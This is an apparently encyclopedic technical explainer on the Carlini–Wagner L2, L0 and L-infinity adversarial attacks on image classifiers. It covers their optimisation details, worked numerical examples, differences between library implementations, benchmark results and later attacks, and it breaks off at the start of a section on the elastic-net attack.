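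In a real image, the search may have to adjust many pixels. Carlini and Wagner report that the search never failed for any of their attacks, and their published success rates are for images after rounding. The 10% result therefore doesn't contradict their figures. Bu and colleagues obtained a version of the attack from Carlini that included the greedy search. On MNIST, it significantly raised the success rate after rounding without increasing distortion. Raising κ also helped the attack succeed after rounding, but made the changes to the image larger.

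The repair can also consider all the pixels together. The simplest version of the method in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) allows each value to be rounded up or down to the neighboring level, and looks for the combination that is hardest to detect while keeping the image adversarial.

An attack can also round as it runs, so that later steps can compensate for the effects of rounding. Zhang and colleagues tested this with their own attack on ImageNet. After 100 iterations, the mean distance was 1.43 with rounding only at the end and 0.32 with rounding at every iteration. It fell to 0.28 when they also adjusted the length of each step to allow for the rounding. DDN also rounds at every iteration.

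Adding rounding to the tanh attack would take more than one extra line of code. A step of 0.01 in w moves a pixel at 0.1 by 0.0018, which is less than half a level. Rounding after every such step would keep the pixel at its starting level.

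## The L2 attack: searching for the trade-off constant and setting confidence

With the logit-margin loss and the tanh substitution in place, the L2 attack looks for the w that solves

minimize ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c·f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

where f(x′) = max(max over i≠t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

The first term is the squared L2 distance from the original image x. The second is the loss, weighted by the trade-off constant c. The attacker sets the confidence κ in advance, usually to 0. No single c suits every image, so the attack solves the problem for several values of c and keeps the closest adversarial example it finds.

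### The algorithm

Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, published code for the attack. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. Find the w that reproduces the original image, after shrinking the pixel values very slightly.
2. Set c to 0.001. Set the lower limit on c to 0 and the upper limit to 10¹⁰, which here means that no c has worked yet.
3. Run Adam on w for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, without changing c.
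4. At every step, check whether the current image has the target label with a lead of at least κ. If it does, and it is closer to the original than any image saved so far, save it.
5. If any step in the round succeeded, make c the new upper limit and try the midpoint of the two limits next. If none did, make c the new lower limit. The next c is again the midpoint, or ten times the current c if no c has worked yet.
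6. Return w to its starting value, clear Adam's running averages and go back to step 3. After nine rounds, return the saved image.

One attack can therefore take 90,000 gradient steps. The search approaches the smallest c that works, but the attack may return an image found with a larger c, because step 4 compares images from all the rounds.

### A linear example

Suppose there are only two classes, and the target's logit starts out b below the other one. Let g be the gradient of the target's lead, and suppose it is the same everywhere. Leaving aside the box constraint, and with κ at 0, the attack solves

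minimize ‖δ‖² + c·max(b − g·δ, 0)

Moving δ along g closes the gap fastest. Moving a distance d in that direction leaves a gap of b − ‖g‖d, so the nearest adversarial example is at d = b/‖g‖. Before that point, the total is d² + c(b − ‖g‖d), which is lowest at d = c‖g‖/2. The image therefore reaches the boundary only if c is at least 2b/‖g‖². Any larger c gives the same answer, because the loss is zero past the boundary, so going farther only adds distance.

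With b = 4 and ‖g‖ = 2, the boundary is at distance 2 and the threshold for c is also 2. The search then goes like this:

| Round | c | Distance reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | Failure |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Failure |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Failure |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Failure |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | Success |
| 6 | 5.5 | 2 | Success |
| 7 | 3.25 | 2 | Success |
| 8 | 2.125 | 2 | Success |
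| 9 | 1.5625 | 1.5625 | Failure |

Round 5 already finds the exact minimum, so the last four rounds don't improve the result. On a real network they often do, because a smaller c tends to give an image closer to the original.

The threshold also equals 2d/‖g‖, where d is the distance to the boundary. The attack needs a larger c if the network's boundaries are far from the image or its logits respond weakly to the pixels. Doubling all the logits halves the threshold without changing any label. An attacker therefore can't choose one c for all networks.

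The squared distance has zero slope at the original image, so even a tiny c moves the image a little. With plain distance, the total in the example would be d + c·max(4 − 2d, 0), and the image would not move unless c was above 1/‖g‖, or 0.5. Carlini and Wagner used this condition to explain why some losses work better than others.

### Confidence

The confidence κ is the lead in logits that the target class must reach before the loss stops falling. With κ = 4, the loss in the example becomes max(4 − 2d, −4), which stops falling at d = 4. The perturbation is twice as long as before, and the threshold for c doubles to 4. In general, the distance is (b + κ)/‖g‖. Raising κ from 0 to 4 also raises the target's probability from 50% to 98%, because a lead of 4 logits makes the target e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as the other class.

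The cutoff at −κ stops the optimizer from increasing the distance to gain confidence beyond κ. Without it, the total would be d² + c(4 − 2d), which is lowest at d = c no matter how large c is. With c = 10, the image would move a distance of 10, five times as far as necessary, and the target would lead by 16. With the cutoff, κ determines how far past the boundary the image goes, and c only has to be large enough to get it there.

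Because κ is measured in logits, the distance that a given κ adds varies between networks. If a network's logits are 100 times larger, as defensive distillation makes them, a lead of 4 still means 98% confidence but adds only a hundredth as much distance. Carlini and Wagner kept κ at 0 for their main results and raised it when they wanted adversarial examples that would transfer to another model.

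### Whether the penalty form is equivalent to the original problem

The original problem was to find the closest image with label t. Carlini and Wagner state that the penalty form is equivalent, meaning that for some c the two problems have the same optimal solution. They don't prove this, and whether it is true depends on the loss.

Part of the claim is easy to prove for a loss with a cutoff. If κ = 0 and, for some c, the image with the lowest total has the target label, then that image is the closest adversarial example. Any closer image with that label would also have zero loss, so its total would be lower, which is a contradiction.

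Some c brings the lowest-total image into the target's region if the loss rises at some minimum rate as an image moves away from that region. With a large enough c, entering the region then lowers the loss term by more than it raises the distance term. Networks built from ReLU units, like the ones Carlini and Wagner trained, meet this condition as long as some valid image gets the target label. Their logits are made up of finitely many linear pieces, so any nonzero slope has at least some minimum size. A squared loss would not meet the condition. In the linear example, d² + c(4 − 2d)² is lowest at d = 8c/(1 + 4c), which is below 2 for every c, so the image never reaches the target's region.

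For a loss without a cutoff, the claim can be false. Suppose the attacker has only three images to choose from:

| Image | Squared distance | Loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | c |
| Near adversarial example | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Far adversarial example | 5 | −3 | 5 − 3c |

The near example has the lowest total only if c is both at least 4 and at most 1/3, which is impossible. If the loss stops at zero, the far example's total is 5, and the near example has the lowest total for any c above 4. Cross-entropy and the smoothed losses f3 and f7 keep falling after the label changes, so the equivalence isn't guaranteed for them.

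Even where the claim is true, it applies only to the best possible solution, and Adam may find a worse one. If Adam always found the best solution, every c above the threshold would give the same distance, as in the linear example, so any increase in distance at larger c means that Adam failed to find it.

### How c affects the attack on a real network

Carlini and Wagner measured the effect of the trade-off constant c on MNIST with the loss f6, trying values from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when c was above 1, but values above 1 produced adversarial examples farther from the originals.

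Carlini and Wagner blame the greedy first steps that an oversized c causes, when the optimizer follows the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In a linear network, that direction is right all the way to the boundary. In a real network, the gradient changes along the way, and the initially steepest route may lead to a distant part of the boundary. The distance term can then pull the image back only as far as the nearest local minimum.

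Adam probably also slows the return. In the linear example with c = 100, the slope of the total is −196 just before the boundary and 4 just after it. Adam's running average of gradient size covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, so after a stretch of gradients near 196, a gradient of 4 produces a step about a fiftieth of the usual length.

The attack searches for the smallest c that works because that c usually does almost as well as any other. In 70% of attempts, it gave a distance within 5% of the best that the same attack achieved with any c, and in 98% of attempts it was within 30%. The true minimum could be lower still, since a different attack might find a closer image. In the remaining 2% of attempts, some larger c did much better. Keeping the closest image from all the rounds recovers some of that loss if the search happens to try a good c.

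Binary search also assumes that if one c works, every larger one will. An imperfect optimizer can fail even when c is large enough, and the search then never tries a smaller one. If the user asks for ten or more rounds, Carlini's code retries the smallest c known to work in the last round.

### Random restarts

A better c doesn't always help, because gradient descent from the original image can miss the closest adversarial example. Suppose the loss is the smaller of 6 − 20δ₁ and 7 − 70δ₂, cut off at zero, so that brightening either of two pixels can change the label. At the original image the first expression is smaller, so the gradient involves only the first pixel, and the attack ends at distance 0.3, although brightening only the second pixel by 0.1 would have been enough.

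Carlini and Wagner therefore describe running the optimizer from several random starting points near the original image. They draw the points uniformly from a ball whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In the two-pixel case, nearly half of the points in that ball lead to the closer solution.

In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. For an MNIST image, with 784 pixel values, 99% of the volume is in the outermost 0.6% of the radius. Nearly every starting point is therefore about as far from the original image as the closest adversarial example found so far, but in a random direction.

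The published code omits the restarts and begins every round at the original image, so its attack is somewhat weaker than the one in the paper.

### Results on undefended networks

The L2 attack succeeded on every attempt against undefended networks. Carlini and Wagner compared its mean distances with those of DeepFool, the best earlier L2 attack:

| Dataset | Best case | Average case | Worst case | DeepFool |
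|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 0.91 |

DeepFool accepts any wrong label, so its results should be compared with the L2 attack's best case. Its distances were about 1.6 times as large on MNIST, 5 times on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 times on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner say that their L0 and L2 attacks reduced distortion by a factor of 2 to 10, which slightly overstates the L2 improvement on MNIST.

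An average distance of 0.33 on CIFAR-10 is a root-mean-square change of about 1.5 brightness levels per color value. Carlini and Wagner report that all the CIFAR-10 examples they displayed were visually indistinguishable from the originals. They report the same for almost all the MNIST examples they displayed. One of the few exceptions was a 7 altered so that the classifier read it as a 6.

The Carlini–Wagner attack used more computation than DeepFool, which usually stops after a few steps. Its best-case figure is the closest result from nine targeted attacks, or 100 on ImageNet, each with its own search for c. Carlini and Wagner report that their L2 and L∞ attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though no attack took more than a few minutes per image. That speed may be acceptable to an attacker, but Rony and colleagues consider it impractical for training a network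 on adversarial examples.

The DeepFool results also came from Carlini and Wagner's own reimplementation, but a later comparison by other researchers supports their ranking. In *AttackBench* (2024), Cinà, Rony and colleagues ran over 100 implementations of untargeted attacks on the same networks. Each attack's optimality score is 100% if it always came as close to the original image as the best of the attacks tested. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the version of DeepFool in the attack library Foolbox scored 67.2%, and Foolbox's Carlini–Wagner attack scored 95.8%.

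### Differences between implementations

Several software libraries include their own version of the L2 attack. Foolbox uses the same main settings as Carlini's code, but others, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, ARES and MindArmour, do far less computation by default. MindArmour's attack is in Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* (2019).

| Program | Search rounds | Steps per round | First c | Maximum steps |
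|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | 9 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 90,000 |
| Foolbox | 9 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 90,000 |
| Baidu | 5 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| Huawei | 5 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| ARES | 4 | 200 | 0.01 | 800 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Torchattacks | None | 50 | 1 (fixed) | 50 |

The step counts aren't fully comparable. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox adds a line search, which tries several lengths for each step. ARES has a learning rate of 0.2, twenty times Carlini's, so it takes larger but less precise steps.

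A short search also limits which values of c the attack can try. Baidu's and Huawei's programs multiply c by 10 until the attack succeeds, so in five rounds they can't try a value above 100. In the linear example, they would first succeed in round 4, at c = 10, and have one round left to try 5.5.

Torchattacks leaves out the search for c because it takes too long, according to its documentation. The documentation also warns that the default c rarely produces adversarial images and recommends a higher value "like 1", but the default is already 1. The warning probably dates from a version with a smaller default.

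A fixed c can be too large for one network and too small for another. Cinà and colleagues tested the libraries on an undefended CIFAR-10 network and on one that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples so that the network learns to resist them. Each cell gives the success rate, then the optimality score:

| Implementation | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network |
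|---|---|---|
| Foolbox | 100%, 95.8% | 100%, 94.4% |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 99.5%, 84.8% | 61.2%, 68.8% |
| Torchattacks | 100%, 65.3% | 72.9%, 84.4% |

On the undefended network, Torchattacks always succeeded but changed the images more than necessary, which is consistent with c = 1 being too large. On the adversarially trained network, it failed on 27.1% of images, which suggests that c = 1 was too small for them. That fits the formula 2d/‖g‖, because adversarial training moves the boundaries farther from the images. Early stopping may explain part of the excess change on the undefended network, where Torchattacks stopped after about 200 steps. It stops if the total has risen between two checkpoints.

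These success rates count adversarial examples at any distance from the original image. With no distance limit, an attacker can always replace the image with a picture of something else, so every failure is a fault of the attack. Someone who tested the adversarially trained network only with Torchattacks might conclude that more than a quarter of its images were safe, although Foolbox's version of the same attack fooled the network on all of them.

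The gap was wider on a network protected by gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Foolbox succeeded on 99.3% of images there, Torchattacks on 51.4% and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox on 36.9%. The version in another library, CleverHans, searches for c but succeeded on only 59.8%, so the search was not enough by itself.

Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. They adjusted the attacks' step counts to fit, so these scores don't exactly reflect the libraries' default settings. The limit put the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox at a disadvantage because it computes the gradients of the two logits in the margin separately, which takes two backward passes where one would do. Torchattacks ran for several times its default 50 steps, so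 it might do worse with its default settings.

Some programs also differ from the attack in ways that their settings don't show. To find the highest logit other than the target's, Carlini's code subtracts 10,000 from the target's logit before taking the maximum. Torchattacks instead replaces the target's logit with 0, which becomes the maximum if all the other logits are negative. It also treats a negative target logit as 0. If the logits are −1 and −3 and the second class is the target, the true margin is 2, but Torchattacks computes 0 and has no gradient to follow.

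Torchattacks and Huawei's program also use κ in the loss but not in the test for success. In the linear example with κ = 4, the image passes distance 2 on its way to distance 4. Both programs save the closest image with the wrong label, so they return one near distance 2. A user who raises κ to test high-confidence adversarial examples may get ordinary ones.

By default, Huawei's program stops as soon as every image in the batch has been misclassified once. For a single image, this means it returns the first adversarial example it finds, before the distance term can draw the image closer to the original and before it tries a smaller c. The user can turn this off, but the program doesn't clear its record of successes between rounds, so after one success it treats every later c as successful and keeps lowering c even when the attack is failing.

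*AttackBench* found similar discrepancies in other attacks, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which reviews its results, advises auditing an implementation before using it to judge a model. A linear classifier is a convenient first check because the correct distance is known to be (b + κ)/‖g‖, as long as the solution stays inside the box. This check would expose the mistake with κ but not a c that is too large, since an oversized c does little harm on a linear classifier.

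## The L0 and L-infinity attacks

The squared distance in the L2 attack penalizes every changed pixel, and its gradient with respect to a pixel grows with the size of that pixel's change. The L0 and L∞ distances give gradient descent much less information.

Reducing a pixel's change from 0.3 to 0.29 doesn't alter the L0 count, so the slope is zero. The count falls only when the pixel returns exactly to its original value. Trying every set of pixels is also impractical, because there are about 10³³ ways to choose 16 pixels from an MNIST image. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) point out in *σ-zero* that finding the smallest L0 change is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

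The L∞ distance has a nonzero gradient only for the pixel that has changed most. The change to any other pixel can grow without increasing the distance until it becomes the largest.

Carlini and Wagner's L0 and L∞ attacks repeatedly solve an easier problem, tightening a restriction after each success. The L0 attack reduces the number of pixels that may change, and the L∞ attack lowers the limit on how much any pixel may change.

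### The L0 attack

The L0 attack starts with permission to change every pixel. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the L2 attack on the permitted pixels only.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss at the resulting adversarial example, and multiply each pixel's slope gᵢ by its change δᵢ. The size of the product estimates how much that pixel's change lowered the loss.
3. Freeze the pixel that contributed least, returning it to its original value for good.
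4. Start the next round from the current adversarial example.

When the L2 attack fails, the L0 attack returns the last image that worked. Starting each L2 run from the previous solution saves a lot of time, because freezing one more pixel usually changes the solution very little.

Read literally, the paper's formula for step 3 selects the wrong pixel, the one with the smallest gᵢ·δᵢ. A helpful change lowers the loss, so its product is negative, and the smallest product belongs to the most helpful pixel. The accompanying text makes clear that the step should select the least helpful pixel, and the published code compares absolute values.

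### A four-pixel example

Suppose an image has the pixels (0.8, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5), and the target's logit trails the other class by

1.2 − 5δ₁ − 5δ₂ − 3δ₃ − δ₄

The gap's slopes for the four pixels are −5, −5, −3 and −1. The box constraint lets the first two pixels brighten by at most 0.2 and the other two by at most 0.5. Because the gap is linear, the L2 attack changes each pixel in proportion to its slope unless a pixel reaches its limit. In round 1, the changes are (0.10, 0.10, 0.06, 0.02), which close the gap by 0.50, 0.50, 0.18 and 0.02. Pixel 4 contributes least, so the attack freezes it.

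| Round | Permitted pixels | Changes | Contributions | Pixel frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.06, 0.02 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.18, 0.02 | 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.102, 0.102, 0.061 | 0.51, 0.51, 0.18 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.60, 0.60 | 2 (tied with 1) |
| 4 | 1 | Fails: needs 0.24, has 0.20 | | |

The attack returns the image from round 3, with two changed pixels. Neither pixel can change the classification alone, so neither can be dropped. But the set isn't the smallest possible, because brightening pixel 3 by 0.4 would have been enough on its own. The attack froze pixel 3 in round 2, when the steeper pixels were contributing most of the change in the classifier's output, and it never unfreezes a pixel.

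Carlini and Wagner describe the resulting set of pixels as minimal but possibly not minimum. Their stopping rule doesn't quite guarantee a minimal set, because a failed round shows only that the attack needed the pixel it had just frozen. If the image had no pixel 2, the attack would get down to pixels 1 and 3, contributing 0.88 and 0.32. It would freeze pixel 3, fail, and return both pixels, although pixel 1 was unnecessary.

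Carlini and Wagner found that ranking pixels by the size of their change alone, which is simpler, gave 1.5 times the L0 distortion. In the example, both rankings give the same order. They also agree whenever the L2 attack has fully converged and no pixel is close to black or white, because each change is then proportional to the pixel's slope. The difference presumably comes from pixels that reach the limit of their range and from L2 runs that stopped early. For instance, a pixel at 0.98 can brighten by only 0.02, but with a slope of −20 it contributes 0.4.

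### Choosing c by doubling

Each round also needs a value for the trade-off constant c. The L0 attack starts with a very small c, such as 10⁻⁴, and doubles it whenever the L2 attack fails, instead of using the L2 attack's binary search. The search stops once c exceeds a fixed limit, such as 10¹⁰. The L∞ attack uses the same procedure.

In the example, the L2 attack succeeds once c reaches a threshold of 2 × 1.2 divided by the sum of the squared slopes of the permitted pixels. In round 1 the threshold is 0.04, so c stops doubling at 0.0512, after nine failures. The threshold rises to 0.041 and then 0.048 as the attack excludes pixels, but 0.0512 is still large enough. In round 4 no value of c works, and the attack stops after 38 more doublings, when c has passed 10¹⁰. Doubling can overshoot the threshold by a factor of almost two, which tends to lengthen the L2 perturbation. This matters less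 in the L0 attack, which minimizes only the number of changed pixels.

### The published L0 code

Freezing a single pixel per round would take hundreds of rounds on MNIST and tens of thousands on ImageNet. The code in *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) freezes several at once. If m pixels differ from the original, it freezes up to 0.3√m of them, rounded up, but stops sooner if it reaches one with a high score. The limit is 9 pixels when all 784 differ and 2 when 16 do. If the next round fails, the code doesn't try freezing fewer, so the attack may change a pixel or two more than necessary.

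Villalba (2020) comments in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_l0* that even this was too slow for speech recordings. The hyperion version can freeze up to half of the changed samples in one round.

Carlini's code also scores pixels differently from the paper. It takes the gradient of the whole objective, including the distance term, at a point where the target already leads by the small margin the code requires. The loss is flat there, so nearly all of the gradient seems to come from the distance term, and the score mostly measures how far a pixel has moved. In color images, the code also adds up a pixel's three color changes before taking the absolute value. A pixel with 0.3 more red and 0.3 less green therefore scores zero, and the code may freeze it even if it matters a great deal.

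### Growing a set and shrinking one

JSMA, the earlier L0 attack, works in the opposite direction, starting with an empty set and adding pixels in pairs. It must estimate a pixel's effect before changing it. The Carlini–Wagner attack chooses which pixels to remove by how much they contribute to an adversarial example that already works, and it can readjust the remaining pixels after each removal.

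*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives this design some support. It compared gradient-based rankings of pixels with the true effects of adding or removing them, partway through sparse attacks. On four ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks, the rank correlation was 0.63 to 0.65 for removing pixels and 0.06 to 0.12 for adding them. A full-sized change to one pixel is too large for the gradient to predict its effect well. But on seven of twelve CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation for removals was 0.25 or less, and on two networks trained against sparse attacks, the gradient ranked pixels in roughly the wrong order. The measurements also come from images with a few fully changed pixels, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack begins with dense L2 solutions.

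### L0 results on undefended networks

Carlini and Wagner ran JSMA in two forms, one using the gradients of the probabilities and the other those of the logits. The table gives the mean number of changed pixels:

| Dataset | Attack | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| MNIST | JSMA, probabilities | 17 | 45 | 100 |
| MNIST | JSMA, logits | 20 | 56 | 180 |
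| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner L0 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | JSMA, probabilities | 25 | 110 | 240 |
| CIFAR-10 | JSMA, logits | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner L0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

Every attack in the table always succeeded, except JSMA with logits, which had a 98% success rate in the worst case on MNIST. On MNIST, the new attack changed 16 pixels in the average case, about a third as many as JSMA. The gap may be somewhat smaller, since JSMA's inventors reported a mean of about 32 pixels, though on a different network and with a cap on the number of changes.

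JSMA couldn't run on ImageNet because its search over pairs of values would take about 2³⁶ (69 billion) operations per step. Without the pairs, its success rate fell so far that Carlini and Wagner counted it as always failing. They describe their own L0 attack as the first published one to produce chosen labels on ImageNet.

The L0 attack changed 410 pixels on ImageNet, or 0.5% of the image, compared with 16 pixels, or 2%, on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner inferred from this that larger images need a smaller fraction of their pixels changed. In the worst case, however, the attack changed a larger fraction on ImageNet (5.8%) than on MNIST (4.2%), though the ImageNet figure is for the hardest of 100 labels and the MNIST figure is for the hardest of nine.

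The L0 attack changes few pixels, but its changes to MNIST digits were visible, more so than the L2 attack's. The altered digits didn't look like their targets, though. When JSMA's inventors started from an all-black image, a reader could recognize the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5 in the results. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attacks, and none of the target digits was recognizable.

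The L0 attack took about as long as the L2 attack from one starting point on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and much longer on ImageNet. It was 2 to 10 times slower than Carlini and Wagner's sped-up version of JSMA.

### The L-infinity attack

Carlini and Wagner first tried the obvious approach for L∞, minimizing c·f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞ directly, and got very poor results. Two pixels are enough to show why. Suppose they have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, and the weighted loss c·f has a slope of −0.45 for each. Shrinking both changes together would lower the total, since the distance would fall faster than the loss would rise. But the distance has a slope of 1 for the larger change and 0 for the other. With a step size of 0.02, gradient descent therefore lowers the larger change by 0.011 and raises the smaller by 0.009:

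| Step | Change to pixel 1 | Change to pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.499 |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.488 |
| 3 | 0.487 | 0.497 |
| 4 | 0.496 | 0.486 |

The two pixels take turns having the largest change. Each moves by about 0.01 at every step, yet after four steps both changes are only 0.004 smaller. In a real image, thousands of pixels may have changes close to the maximum, and the distance term penalizes only one of them at a time.

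The finished attack replaces the distance with a penalty on every change larger than a threshold τ:

minimize c·f(x + δ) + Σᵢ (|δᵢ| − τ)⁺

With τ = 0.45, both pixels in the example have changed by more than the threshold, so the penalty has a slope of 1 for each. The next step reduces both changes by 0.011, to 0.489 and 0.479. A third pixel that has changed by only 0.20 incurs no penalty, so the attack can change it further to compensate for the reductions in the other two.

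The threshold τ starts at 1, where it restricts nothing. If a round ends with every change below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and starts the next round from the current image; otherwise it stops. It takes 53 reductions to bring τ below 1/256, about one brightness level. Because each reduction is 10%, the final threshold can be up to about 11% above the smallest one that would have worked.

The formula in the paper has δᵢ where the one above has |δᵢ|, which is evidently a misprint. Without the absolute value, darkening a pixel would incur no penalty at any threshold, however large the change. Villalba (2020), in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_linf*, and *attack_cw.py*, a program adapted from Foolbox's L2 attack, both use the absolute value. Both programs also save rounds by lowering τ to the largest change made before multiplying by 0.9.

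Villalba's program has a flaw of its own. By default, it ends a round as soon as the input has the desired label, even if its changes are not all below τ. Each round after the first starts from an input that already has that label, so it can end immediately without making any change smaller.

### L-infinity results on undefended networks

The strongest earlier L∞ attack was iterative gradient sign, the many-step version of the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest limit ε at which it worked and compared the mean distances:

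| Dataset | Attack | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner L∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| MNIST | Iterative gradient sign | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner L∞ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterative gradient sign | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet | Iterative gradient sign | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

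On CIFAR-10, the mean distance in the average case fell only from 0.014 to 0.013, about a quarter of one brightness level. In the best case, the older attack's distance was smaller, at 0.0078 against 0.0092. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the new attacks are "never worse" than earlier ones. The clearest gains were for hard targets on ImageNet, where the worst-case distance fell by about two thirds.

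The new attack and iterative gradient sign had nearly equal success rates. The new attack never failed. Iterative gradient sign failed only on ImageNet, in 1% of average-case and 2% of worst-case attempts, but it was about ten times faster than the new attack. Only the single-step method was clearly inadequate for targeted attacks, with average-case success rates of 42% on MNIST, 51% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet.

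Carlini and Wagner also write that on ImageNet they could produce any desired label by flipping the lowest bit of each pixel. Their averages support this only for easy targets, which needed a distance of 0.004, or about one brightness level. The average case needed about 1.5 levels and the worst case about 2.5.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Neither the L0 nor the L-infinity attack is a standard test any more. When researchers today refer to "the Carlini–Wagner attack", they generally mean the L2 version, as in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025). The attack library Foolbox lists only the L2 version.

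The usual L∞ attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and after each one moves the image back within a fixed distance ε of the original. APGD, a later version, adjusts the step size automatically. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses PGD for L∞ and Carlini–Wagner for L2. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) does the same and adds APGD.

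In L∞ results, "Carlini–Wagner" can also refer to an attack that differs from the original. *AGFT* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, reports a Carlini–Wagner attack under L∞ that minimizes the Carlini–Wagner objective with PGD, without the τ penalty or the shrinking threshold.

*AttackBench* suggests why the original fell out of use. Cinà and colleagues averaged each L∞ attack's results over five CIFAR-10 networks, scoring how close it came to the best distances that any attack found:

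| Attack | Success rate | Optimality score |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with targets | 100% | 97.6% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 99.9% | 94.6% |
| Fast gradient sign | 97.6% | 62.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞ | 86.2% | 62.5% |

The Carlini–Wagner figures are for the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which took almost four times as long as targeted APGD. The limit of 2,000 passes through the network hurts an attack with so many nested searches, so the score reflects its efficiency more than what it could find with unlimited time. But the limit doesn't explain every bad result. On one adversarially trained network, another library's version always succeeded but had an optimality score of 0.6%, and it used only about 600 passes.

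The L0 results in *AttackBench* don't include the Carlini–Wagner attack. The top L0 attack there is σ-zero, with optimality scores of 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. It replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation:

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

σ-zero counts a change of 0.3 as 0.99, a change of 0.01 as 0.09, and no change as 0, so gradient descent has a slope to follow. After each step, it also resets changes below a cutoff to zero, raising the cutoff while the image is adversarial and lowering it when the image isn't. σ-zero keeps Carlini and Wagner's logit margin but doesn't need to search for c. The margin term becomes zero once the label is wrong, so the attack alternates between changing the label and removing changes.

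Researchers who instead fix the number of pixels an attacker may change mostly use sparse-AutoAttack. It combines a random search called Sparse-RS with two versions of Sparse-PGD, which adapts PGD to choose both the pixels and their values. According to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, σ-zero and another L0 attack failed on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images as sparse-AutoAttack on a set of CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks. Researchers also use Sparse-PGD on its own, as in *USAD* (2026), which uses it to test a detector on images with 10 to 100 changed pixels.

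The November 2026 paper also introduces a possible successor, Gradient-guided Random Search. This attack changes a fixed number of pixels. At each step it uses gradients to suggest swapping some of them for others, and it accepts a swap only if the loss falls. In 17 of 18 main tests, it at least matched the strongest single attack in sparse-AutoAttack and either beat the full combination or came within one percentage point of it, with less than half the maximum computation.

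## The elastic-net attack and L1 distance

None of Carlini and Wagner's three attacks minimizes L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes. Like L0, this distance favors changing few pixels, but it also has a slope that an optimizer can follow. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, built an L1 attack by adding one term to the L2 attack:

minimize c·f(x, t) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂², subject to x ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

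Here x₀ is the original image, x is the changed one, f is the logit-margin loss and β is the weight of the L1 distance. Setting β = 0 gives the L2 Carlini–Wagner problem. EAD stands for "elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks". The name comes from the elastic net, a penalty used in statistics that mixes L1 with squared L2.

### Why some pixels stay unchanged

The squared distance has zero slope at the original image, so the attack changes a pixel even when that lowers the loss only slightly. The L1 term β|δᵢ| has slope β however small the change, so a pixel keeps its original value unless changing it lowers the weighted loss c·f at a rate above β.

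In the four-pixel toy classifier from the first section, "dog" trails "cat" by 0.5, and the gradient of dog's lead is (10, −10, −1, 1). The L1 term changes the solution as follows:

| β | Changes | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.0248, −0.0248, −0.0025, 0.0025) | 0.0545 | 0.0352 |
| 0.01 | (0.025, −0.025, 0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.0354 |

With β = 0.01, the smallest c that works is 0.006. The weighted loss then has a slope of 0.06 for the first two pixels and 0.006 for the last two. Because 0.006 is below β, the last two pixels don't change. With the L1 term alone, any split of the total change of 0.05 between the first two pixels would be equally good, but the squared term makes the even split best.

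### The shrinkage-thresholding step

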